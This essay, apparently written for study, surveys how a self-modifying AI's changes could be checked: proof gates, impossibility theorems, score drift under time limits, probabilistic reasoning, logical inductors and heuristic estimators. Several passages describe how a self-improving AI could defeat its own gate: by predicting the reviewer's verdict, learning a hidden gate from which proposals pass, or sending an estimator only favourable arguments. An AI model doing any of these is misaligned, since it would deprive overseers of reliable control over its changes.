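Steunebrink had written Sleight, a system in which programs can inspect and change their own code, variables and pending function calls while they run. He also wanted a program to be able to choose when to examine itself, instead of waiting for a fixed time such as each night, so Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem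 solved.

He had not yet got the machine to prove anything about itself. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program inside Sleight could reason about them, and he thought Löb's theorem might cause difficulties. It was also unclear how well automated provers would work, because they commonly assume that the data they reason about stay the same, and here the data would include the running prover.

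Earlier designers of self-inspecting languages had imagined an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the next and each open to change. Steunebrink used a single interpreter and a stack of saved states, because the behaviour of an infinite tower would have no foundation. His choice seems right for a Gödel machine, whose hardware axioms have to describe something that stays fixed. Steunebrink was not optimistic about starting such a machine and waiting for results. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time with their AI systems, test them occasionally and correct them.

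In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that recursively improved itself. He pointed out that a safety proof applies only to particular source code, so each rewrite needs a new proof, though he suspected that re-proving slightly modified code would be easier than starting from scratch. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical systems have replaced the proof requirement with statistical approximations. For example, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts a change on the basis of a statistical certificate.

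Proofs are more practical when a rewrite only has to preserve what a program computes. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents look for a faster program and a Lean proof that it is equivalent to the old one. One of the old programs finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying both including and skipping each element. For an increasing list of 30 numbers, it explores about a billion branches. The faster version uses a table. The hard part is proving the two equivalent, because the table is organised by position in the list, while the old program keeps track of the remaining elements and the last one chosen.

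When a proof attempt fails, the agent can't tell whether the new program is wrong or the proof is incomplete. It has to divide its effort between improving the program and proving it correct. A Gödel machine would face the same choice, but with a much harder theorem, because it would have to prove both that a change preserves the program's results and that the change is worth making.

### No automatic gate is both sound and complete

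No automatic gate could accept every improvement and reject every other change, even with perfect axioms and unlimited time. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* for a simple model in which every agent is a program. A score J measures each program's true quality, and may be impossible to compute. A gate V takes the current program p and a candidate q, and always stops with 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The gate is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts every such q.

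For their main theorem they choose a very simple score. J(p) is 1 if p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise J(p) is 0. Now suppose some gate V is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and consider this candidate:

```
q, given the input 0:
    compute V(p, q)
    if the result is 1 (accept), output 0
    if the result is 0 (reject), output 1
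```

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. V has accepted a change that is no improvement, so it isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. V has rejected a real improvement, so it isn't complete. Therefore V can't be both sound and complete.

The candidate has to refer to its own text, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s shows that it can. The theorem says that for any mechanical procedure f that turns programs into programs, some program q behaves exactly as f(q) does. Here f turns any program e into one that computes V(p, e) and outputs the opposite, so q computes V(p, q) and outputs the opposite. This program always stops because the gate always stops.

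The argument works for almost any score. Moser and colleagues assume only that the score depends on what a program does, not how it is written, and that some program scores higher than another. The candidate then imitates the worse program if the gate accepts the candidate, and the better one if the gate rejects it. So a more realistic measure, such as expected reward in a random environment, doesn't avoid the problem.

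Much of this follows from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once p is fixed, "better than p" is a property that some programs have and others lack, so the theorem applies. Yampolskiy had already cited Rice's theorem as an obstacle to testing redesigned code. Schmidhuber had replied that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. His reply is fair if a designer can limit what the machine will encounter, but the machine still has to find its proofs in the time it has.

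Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates nearly follows from Rice's theorem, and that all their techniques are classical. Their proof constructs a candidate that defeats the gate, which shows how a program could exploit a reviewer whose verdict it can predict. They formalised the main theorems in Lean.

### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues show that a weaker goal than judging every candidate is also impossible. No search program can examine a stream of proposals and always return an improvement when the stream contains one, even if the program can read the code that generates the proposals.

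Their generator proposes a special candidate q first and then the current program p over and over. When q runs, it computes what the search program returns for this stream, then outputs 0 if the answer is q and 1 otherwise. If the search returns q, q is no better than p. If it doesn't, q is an improvement, so the search has to return something, but the only other proposal is p, which isn't an improvement on itself.

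Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. Because it always stops, it can use only a limited number of flips on any given pair of programs. Another program can therefore try every outcome and accept if at least half lead to acceptance. This second program uses no randomness and is always right, but the main theorem shows that no such program exists.

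Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to construct q, but q still exists. Secrecy can also become less effective over time, because an AI that sees which of its proposals pass can learn to predict the gate's decisions. A gate that keeps a record of earlier cases has the same weakness, because in any given state it is an ordinary gate and some candidate defeats it. Splitting the work between a proposing agent and a reviewing agent makes no difference in principle, because a single program can simulate both.

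The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always stops with a verdict. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the theorem's limit doesn't show that people would be good judges of the changes, and they might well miss improvements or accept bad changes for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

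### A time limit, and how scores can drift

The impossibility disappears if the designer limits both the running time and the number of proposals. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A search program can generate up to B proposals, allow a fixed number of steps for generating each one, run each for T steps, and return the first with a higher J_T than the current program. This search always finishes. It returns only programs that improve on the current one by J_T, and it returns one whenever the proposals generated in time include such a program.

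The troublesome candidate fails here because it has to run the entire search to find out whether the search will return it, and that takes more than T steps. Its J_T is therefore 0, and the search correctly rejects it. But the candidate eventually finishes and outputs 1 because the search rejected it, so it was an improvement by the original score. The time limit therefore guarantees a correct verdict only by the time-limited score.

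Moser and colleagues extend this result to agents that interact with an environment, but only under demanding assumptions. The possible actions and observations must be finite in number, and the probabilities and rewards must be fractions that the gate can calculate exactly. Even then, the calculation may be enormous. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, the gate might have to consider 10²⁰ histories.

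Repeated changes create a different problem, one that needs no self-reference and no hostile program. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs for 2k tasks. Program number i solves i of the tasks immediately, solves another 2k − 2i correctly but only after the time limit, and gets the remaining i wrong. Each new program solves one more task in time, but it also gets one more task wrong. For k = 3 the series looks like this:

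| Program | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The measured score rises at every step, so a gate that is sound and complete for that score accepts every change, even though the true score falls. In general, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

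Something similar could happen to the backup AI if its gate stopped each restore test after one minute. A program that restores every file in ten minutes would score zero, so the gate would select one that restores half the files in seconds and loses the rest.

Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. If the new limit is long enough, this would reveal the late successes and therefore the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the AI adapted its proposals to the schedule of these checks.

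### What a sound gate gives up

The impossibility theorem rules out only the combination of soundness and completeness. A gate that accepts a change only with a proof of improvement is sound if its axioms are true, and it always stops because checking a finished proof takes finite time. But Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

To see why, take their simple score and let q be a program that just outputs 1. Then q improves on p exactly when p, given the input 0, never outputs 1. Suppose a computer could list every such p. We could then find out whether any program ever outputs 1, given the input 0, by running it while watching the list, because it would eventually either output 1 or appear on the list. But this is a version of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, so no computer can produce the list.

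A computer can, however, list everything that a proof-checking gate would accept, by going through all possible proofs in order of length. That list therefore can't match the true improvements. Since the gate is sound, the list contains no false improvements, so it must leave out some true ones. The number left out must be infinite, because if it were finite, a programmer could add the missing ones by hand and complete the list.

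In this example, the gate can't always prove that the old program fails. If a designer already knows that p outputs 0, a record of the new program running and outputting 1 proves that it is an improvement. But no finite run can prove that a new program is safe, because a claim like "This program never deletes the last copy of a file" covers every future step. The argument about lists then applies to the new program, so for any fixed set of true axioms, a proof-checking gate will reject infinitely many safe programs, even if everyone knows that the old program was unsafe.

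The theorem therefore shows that accepting only proven changes has a drawback, but it doesn't refute the approach. The 2013 proposal required a filter that keeps out every invalid method, and such a filter can still exist.

How much is lost depends on which improvements the gate misses, and some of them don't matter. For example, a backup program might also work through all possible proofs in a theory T, one at a time, and delete every file if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, this program never deletes anything, but T can't prove that because it can't prove its own consistency. A gate that relies on T therefore has to reject the program. The company loses nothing, since the same program without the search for a contradiction works just as well and may have a proof. Similarly, a gate that rejects the self-referring candidate q can accept a one-line program that outputs 1.

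When an AI can't prove that a change is useful, it can often look for a version that it can prove useful. The agents in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* already do this when they alter a program to make its proof easier.

Requiring a proof is likely to be a much greater drawback for improvements that depend on facts about the world. Suppose the backup AI has trained a neural network to predict from a disk's vibrations when it will fail. Whether the network is better than the old method depends on how real disks behave, so rewriting its code won't produce a proof. The designers would have to add an axiom about vibrations and failures, which they might get wrong. Engineers routinely adopt such changes without a proof, after trying the new method on a few hundred disks. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, "then humans cannot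 do much either".

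## Admitting sound probabilistic reasoning and keeping out the rest

The 2013 commenter's example of a valid method, with its 90% threshold, yields only probable conclusions, which can be false even if the reasoning was good. The designers therefore need another standard for the rules. They can require that a rule never lead from true statements about probabilities to a false one. They can also limit how uncertain a conclusion may be, given the uncertainty of its premises.

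### Coherent probabilities

Write P(A) for the probability of a statement A, a number from 0 to 1. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls an assignment of probabilities coherent if it obeys three axioms:

- A logical truth, such as "A or not A", has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent statements have the same probability.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The familiar rules of probability follow from these axioms. If A is a logical truth, the third axiom becomes P(B) + P(not B) = 1. A reader of *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* used the axioms to show that a contradiction q has probability 0. The third axiom gives P(q) = P(q and q) + P(q and not q). Both statements on the right are equivalent to q, so P(q) = 2P(q), which means P(q) = 0.

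One way to build a coherent assignment in propositional logic is to give each row of a truth table a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of a statement is then the total weight of the rows in which it is true. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to Haim Gaifman, that extends this to richer languages.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms with an argument about betting. Suppose the backup AI gives probability 0.6 to "disk 3 will fail this year" and also 0.6 to "disk 3 won't fail this year". It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the disk fails, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookie who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against a coherent AI, because by its own probabilities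 every ticket, and therefore every collection of tickets, has an expected gain of zero. A collection with an expected gain of zero can't lose in every case.

One could object that the argument shows only that the AI should turn down one of the tickets, not that its beliefs are faulty. This objection is somewhat plausible for a person who never gambles, but the backup AI can't avoid gambling. When it decides whether to spend money on a spare disk, it bets on whether the old one will fail. Incoherent probabilities could lead it to pay for both sides of the same bet.

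Coherence is still a weak requirement, because it doesn't exclude the commenter's example of an invalid method, setting the probability of a statement to 0. An AI can do that coherently if it adjusts its other probabilities to match. No evidence could then raise the probability above 0, because updating multiplies the old probability by another number. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) discusses the usual remedy, Cromwell's rule, which reserves probability 0 for logically false statements and 1 for logically true ones. A designer would have to add this rule to the axioms.

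### From uncertain premises to an uncertain conclusion

The philosopher Ernest Adams found a way to apply deductive rules to premises that are only probable. Let the uncertainty of a statement be U(A) = 1 − P(A). If a rule is valid, then for any coherent probabilities,

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n).

Weighted truth tables show why. Since the rule is valid, every row with a false conclusion also has at least one false premise. The rows with a false conclusion therefore can't weigh more together than the rows with a false premise, which together weigh no more than the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

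Suppose the AI gives each of its ten disks a 95% chance of surviving the year. From ten premises of the form "disk 1 will survive", it can validly infer that all ten will survive. Each premise has an uncertainty of 0.05, and these can add up to 0.5, so the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.5. The probability is exactly 0.5 if two disks never fail in the same year. If the disks fail independently, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. With twenty disks, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

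An AI that treated anything above 90% as settled would accept all ten premises and then accept the conclusion as settled too. The commenter's method has this risk. Suppose A has reached 90% and the AI estimates the probability of B given A at 90%. The probability of B is then 0.81 plus the probability that B is true and A is false, so it lies between 0.81 and 0.91. The method is safe only if the AI carries these probabilities forward. If it forgets the remaining doubt about A and repeats the step, seven steps can leave it with a conclusion that is more likely false than true.

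Adams's criterion also rejects invalid rules. Affirming the consequent, for example, would take the premises "if the disk is full, the backup fails" and "the backup failed" and infer that the disk is full. If all the probability is on the case where the disk is not full and the backup failed anyway, both premises are certain and the conclusion is certainly false. The same construction works for any invalid rule of propositional logic, so with "if" read as in the truth table, the criterion admits exactly the rules that the AI already had. The AI can use it to work out how far to trust a deduction, but not how to learn from a test.

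### A case the checker should separate

Suppose 1% of the company's disks are about to fail. A vibration scan flags 90% of those disks, but also 9% of the healthy ones. The scan flags disk 3. How likely is it that disk 3 is about to fail?

Of 10,000 disks, 100 are failing and the scan flags 90 of them. It also flags 891 of the 9,900 healthy disks. So 90 of the 981 flagged disks are failing, which is about 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in symbols, where F means "the disk is failing", + means "the scan flags it", and P(F | +) is the probability of F given +:

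P(F | +) = P(+ | F) × P(F) / P(+) = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092.

Inferring "a flagged disk is 90% likely to be failing" from "the scan catches 90% of failing disks" confuses P(F | +) with P(+ | F). This error is a probabilistic relative of affirming the consequent. A checker can distinguish it from the valid inference using only their form. The valid inference follows from the axioms, the definition of conditional probability and three stated premises. The invalid one would need a rule that turns P(+ | F) = 0.9 into P(F | +) = 0.9, and the company's own disks are a counterexample to that rule.

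New evidence can overturn even the correct answer. If a second scan makes its mistakes independently of the first, it flags 81 of the 90 failing disks and about 80 of the 891 healthy ones. Two positive results therefore raise the probability to about 50%. A negative second result leaves 9 failing disks and 811 healthy ones, and the probability falls to about 1%. In deductive logic, by contrast, a proof remains valid when premises are added.

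The AI therefore can't store "disk 3 has a 9% chance of failing" in its library the way it stores a theorem. It can store "given these error rates, this failure rate and one positive scan, the chance is 9%", which remains true whatever happens next. Keeping the evidence attached also prevents the AI from using it twice. If the AI records the 9%, forgets where it came from, and then updates on the same scan again, it will reach 50% without any new evidence.

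It must keep the model for a similar reason. Suppose a fan beside disk 3 makes it vibrate. A false alarm on the first scan will then recur on the second, so the second positive result adds no evidence. The 50% figure assumes that the two scans make mistakes independently. Whether they do depends on the scanners and fans, and the rules of probability can't establish it.

### Checking the derivation or checking the record

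One way to enforce good probabilistic reasoning is to leave the kernel unchanged. Probability theory is a branch of mathematics, so the AI can prove statements about probabilities from a stated model and prior (the probability it assigns before seeing the evidence). Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 1996 work by Adams as an example of this approach, which uses deduction to establish facts about a probability distribution that is only partly known.

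Partial knowledge often narrows a probability only to a range. If disk 3 and the disk that mirrors it each have a 10% chance of failing this year, the axioms imply only that the chance of both failing is between 0 and 10%. To prove that it is 1%, the AI needs the premise that the disks fail independently. That premise might be fair if the disks are in different cities, but not if they came from the same faulty batch and share a power supply.

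The kernel can't verify such premises, and the conclusion may depend heavily on them. The table gives the chance that a flagged disk is failing when the scanner stays the same but the disk failure rate changes.

| Share of disks that are failing | Correct answer after one positive scan | Answer by the invalid shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 90% |
| 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 53% | 90% |
| 50% | 91% | 90% |

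An AI that is free to choose its prior can prove almost anything about disk 3 without breaking a rule. The designers would have to accept only priors and models on an approved list, as they do with axioms. This is much more work than approving the axioms of arithmetic, because every new kind of disk or scanner needs new numbers.

The alternative is to ignore how a method works and judge it by its record. A common measure is calibration. If a method is well calibrated, about 30% of the claims it gives a probability of 30% turn out to be true. Judging by record suits a neural network that predicts failures from vibrations, since nobody can write down the model it uses. It would also reveal a false prior, which the kernel would not detect.

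The last row of the table shows how a method's record can mislead. Suppose the designers test the shortcut on a laboratory collection in which half the disks are failing. The shortcut gives 90% where the correct answer is 91%, so it passes. Then the company uses it on its own disks and throws away ten healthy ones for every one that is failing. A method can also be well calibrated but useless. If it gives every disk a 1% chance of failing, it will be right about the proportion but never identify a bad disk.

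Where a model exists, then, it makes sense to have the kernel check the derivation and to test the model against real disks. The shortcut fails the kernel's check whatever collection the designers use. How much testing is enough, especially when the AI proposes a series of changes, is a separate statistical problem.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Much of the AI's uncertainty about a proposed change is about statements that logic already settles, rather than about disks. This is called logical uncertainty. For example, the new program's code and inputs determine whether it will ever delete the last copy of a file, but the AI may not have had time to work this out. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably give a 10% probability to its being a 7, although the digit isn't random.

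A coherent reasoner can't have this kind of doubt. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms must be certain of everything that follows from them. This leads to a more serious objection to the Dutch-book argument, which Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells. A bookie can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the other party doesn't. Someone who sells tickets on the digit at 10 cents each will lose money to anybody who has calculated it. By the argument's standard, then, every reasoner with theorems left to discover is irrational.

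More computing time doesn't cure this, because no program that always finishes can assign coherent probabilities to all statements of arithmetic. Suppose some program did, with probability 1 for every theorem. By the method that produced a self-referring candidate for the gate, a programmer can write this:

```
D:
    compute the probability of "D outputs 1"
    if it is at least 1/2, output 0
    otherwise, output 1
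```

D always stops, so following its calculation gives a proof in arithmetic of what it outputs. The assignment is therefore incoherent whatever probability it gives to "D outputs 1". If that probability is at least 1/2, D outputs 0, so the statement is refutable and should have had probability 0. If it is below 1/2, D outputs 1, so the statement is provable and should have had probability 1.

The obvious compromise is to require coherence only between statements whose connection the AI has already proved. Philosophers have suggested versions of this since the 1960s. This rule requires the AI to change its probabilities when it finds a proof, but it doesn't specify what they should be before then, when the AI has to decide whether to modify itself.

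### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

To trust its successors, an AI also needs beliefs about its own beliefs. In deductive systems, Löb's theorem severely limits such trust. Alfred Tarski had earlier shown that a consistent language with enough arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true, because it would then contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that the limits are weaker when a language describes the probabilities of its own sentences instead of their truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

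The LessWrong post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses a sentence W, which amounts to "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%", to show why a system can't always know its own probabilities exactly. A system that did would have no consistent probability to give W. If it gave W 20%, it would be certain that this is less than 30%, and so certain of W, and should have given it 100%. If it gave W 30% or more, it would be certain that W is false and should have given it 0.

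Christiano's idea was to let the system know its probabilities to any precision short of exactness. For every statement A and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The system can now give W a probability of exactly 0.3. Under the principle, it must be certain that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it can be uncertain whether the value is above or below 0.3. It gives a 30% probability to the value being just under 0.3, which is what W states, so the assignment is consistent. A fixed-point theorem shows that a consistent assignment exists for all sentences at once. In the discussion of the post, one participant defended the lack of exactness by pointing out that programmers never rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

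The principle also works in reverse. If the system gives a probability above 0 to "P(A) is between a and b, inclusive", then P(A) is in that range. Otherwise, P(A) would lie in some open interval outside the range, and the system would give probability 1 to P(A) being in that interval and probability 0 to the original claim. So the system gives probability 0 to any claim about its own probabilities that is off by more than an infinitesimal amount.

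A reader of the draft noticed that its main theorem, as printed, was trivial. A missing mark on one symbol restricted the principle to sentences that don't mention P, and an assignment that used only 0 and 1 could satisfy the restricted version. The proof still established the stronger statement. A proof checker wouldn't have caught the slip, because the printed theorem was true.

The result has serious limits for a self-modifying AI. The proof shows that a suitable P exists but not how to compute it, and the post warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until someone found a computable version and worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it. A system's knowledge of its own probabilities also doesn't make them accurate. For example, it could correctly believe that it gives disk 3 a 1% chance of failing, even if that estimate is far off.

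It may not even make good decisions. One commenter imagined an agent that can take $5 for certain or gamble on a sentence G that amounts to "you assign this statement a probability less than 10%". The gamble pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. By the reasoning used for W, the agent gives G a probability of 10%, so the gamble is worth $9. But the principle seems to permit an agent that is almost certain it won't gamble but believes G would probably be true if it did. Such an agent takes the $5, and because it never gambles, nothing contradicts its belief about what would happen if it did. Another participant had run into similar problems.

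Another way to handle sentences like W is to put only bounds on their probabilities. *How to express self-referential probability* does this for some sentences by adapting a method that Saul Kripke devised for truth. The system might hold only that a sentence's probability is at least 0 and at most 1. This avoids the contradiction, but a gate that compares a probability with a threshold could not produce a result.

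### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues found a computable way to handle logical uncertainty by weakening the Dutch-book argument. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. If the reasoner gives a statement a 75% probability on day n, anyone may buy or sell shares in it that day for 75 cents, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true. A slow deductive process outputs more and more theorems over time, much as mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a database.

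Each trader is a program that places orders every day based on past prices. It is efficient if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On any day, the theorems published so far leave many possibilities open, and the value of a trader's holdings depends on which one is true. A trader exploits the market if, across these possibilities, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains have no upper limit over time. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

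For example, suppose a market permanently prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day risks some money until the theorem appears, then gains 50 cents every day without limit. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose A costs 20 cents, B costs 30 cents, and the process has published a proof of "A or B". Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

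This test is more lenient than the original one, because a bookie who happens to know one digit of π can win only once. To exploit the market, a trader needs an efficient method that keeps finding mispriced statements while its possible losses stay limited. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce prices that withstand all such methods. The construction has two steps:

1. For any one trader there are prices at which it doesn't want to trade. The traders' orders have to vary smoothly with the prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.
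2. The program combines all the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets the prices at which that trader stands still.

The smoothness also handles a sentence like "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at any higher price would make money whatever the price was. But a smooth trader has to phase out its buying as the price approaches 50 cents, so the market can find a price near 50 cents at which the trader won't trade.

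Many useful properties follow from this requirement. A logical inductor's prices converge, since otherwise a trader could keep profiting forever by buying low and selling high, and in the limit they are coherent. Long before then, the inductor learns patterns. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. Eventually, the inductor is confident by day n that the program's output on the nth input will be 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program on that input would take vastly longer. If the late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

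This design is interesting for a rule library because it doesn't screen methods before admitting them. Every efficient method may trade, including the shortcut about flagged disks, and methods that predict badly lose their money and influence. A mathematician asked under Yuan's post whether such an algorithm could notice analogies between fields. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of its inventors, replied that if people have a repeatable way of making creative leaps, some efficient trader presumably uses it, and the inductor's probabilities must become at least as accurate as those leaps.

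Logical inductors also have a kind of trust in themselves that deductive systems can't have. They learn to estimate their own current probabilities with an error that shrinks to zero, and they trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. Roughly, if an inductor supposes that further computation will lead it to give a statement more than 90%, its probability for the statement under that supposition is already at least about 90%. This resembles the step from "T proves A" to A, but Löb's theorem doesn't forbid it, because the inductor's trust is approximate and doesn't rely on proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as "strong trust in their own reasoning process".

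An inductor that works from ordinary arithmetic also learns to expect that no proof within a given computable length limit will reach a contradiction, however fast that limit grows. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length, because the axioms don't settle that.

This self-trust concerns the same algorithm with more time to run, whereas the backup AI needs to trust a different program's actions as well as its beliefs. A logical inductor makes no decisions, not even about which questions to consider. In announcing it, Benson-Tilsen's colleagues at MIRI called it computable "though inefficient", and the 2016 paper describes it as impractical.

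The guarantees are also asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens eventually and give no useful date. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days makes no difference to whether a market is a logical inductor. As they point out, someone could set the probability of every statement to 0 on day 23 and it would still qualify. That is the commenter's own example of an invalid method, applied to everything at once. Early probabilities can also be absurd without any tampering. An inductor that hasn't yet learnt how "and" works might give B 1% and "A and B" 12% on day 17, which would make A 1,200% likely given B. (The definition caps such values at 100%.)

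If finitely many days never matter, the gate's designers cannot determine from any finite record whether a system is a logical inductor. They would have to prove from its source code that it is one. Even then, they would have no assurance about the particular day on which the AI proposed to change how it deletes files.

### Estimates from arguments that fall short of proof

A logical inductor relies on a way of reasoning only after that reasoning has built up a good record, whereas mathematicians can often recognise a good argument the first time they see it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, want to formalise this ability. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it has a complete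 proof, an estimator always gives an answer and revises it when somebody supplies another argument.

They rely mainly on the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how A and B are related, the estimator takes P(A and B) to be P(A) × P(B). The AI that knew only that two disks each had a 10% chance of failing would then guess a 1% chance that both would fail, and would change its guess if it learned that they shared a power supply.

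The presumption is famously applied to twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N grows, so the argument implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs, though nobody has proved this. The two events are related in some known ways (if x is odd, so is x + 2), and accounting for these raises the estimated number of pairs by about 30%.

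The same argument would give infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, again with probability 1. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example from Fermat's last theorem. Under the presumption, the probability that some cube is the sum of two other positive cubes is 1. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, further analysis shows that all large solutions arise from small ones in this way, and there are no small ones, so the probability falls to 0. These probabilities account for coincidence but not for a connection that nobody has noticed, so a gate should not treat a heuristic probability of 1 as a proof.

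Heuristic arguments could still help a designer in ways that proofs and tests cannot. Suppose a new program would delete the last copy of a file on one input in 2²⁵⁶. Random testing would need about 2²⁵⁶ runs to distinguish this failure rate from one in 2⁵¹², but an argument about the program's structure might do so quickly. To study such cases on a small scale, Christiano and colleagues use circuits of logic gates and ask how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. For one small circuit, treating all the gates as independent gives an estimate of 30/64, but the true answer is 16/64. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input, and a good estimator would correct it once given that fact.

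A 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have. Among other things, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, a proof that a quantity is at least 0 should keep the estimate at or above 0, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change the estimate. The paper reports no known estimator with all six properties.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, which gives 90 in total. A proof that the first digit is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 moves it back to 90. After all twenty proofs it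 reaches the true value, 78. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator shouldn't expect it to move the estimate up or down, because if it did, it should have moved already. In symbols, if G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is some smaller part of that set, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator could meet this condition just by having a special rule for questions about its own output. The 2024 paper therefore also considers an outside standard, which requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a known range of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. For one basic task, estimating the average product of several related normal (bell-curve) variables, computing such an estimator is #P-hard if it has to combine the predictors linearly. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to puzzles like sudoku,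 which nobody knows how to do efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues show that approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions, and they leave the general case open.

Even a perfect estimator would be easier to mislead than a proof checker. Suppose a change has three separate effects on the number of recoverable files, each either +1 or −1, and the estimator has no information about them. It estimates a total of 0. The AI then submits a proof that the first effect is +1, and the estimate rises to +1. If the other two effects are both −1, the true total is −1, so a correct argument has made the estimate worse. This can happen by accident, but the 2022 paper predicts that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them.

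With a sound kernel, the AI's reasons for choosing a proof don't matter, because the proven statement is true whatever the AI leaves out. An estimator's answer, by contrast, depends on which arguments it receives, so an AI that is trying to get a change accepted has a reason to send only the favourable ones. A designer could have a second program look for arguments against each change, but the estimate would then be reliable only if that program searched at least as well as the AI.

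## Accepting changes on test results, round after round

A designer who doesn't want to judge the AI's arguments for a change can test the change instead. The backup AI would then need no proof to adopt its neural network for predicting disk failures. But a bad change can pass a test by luck, and an AI that keeps modifying itself runs this risk with every change.

### A program that kept score of its own heuristics

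Self-modification based on measured results goes back to Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976. It consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which described how to use and change heuristics. Eurisko stored each concept as a record with named slots. One slot, called Worth, held a number that rose or fell with experience.

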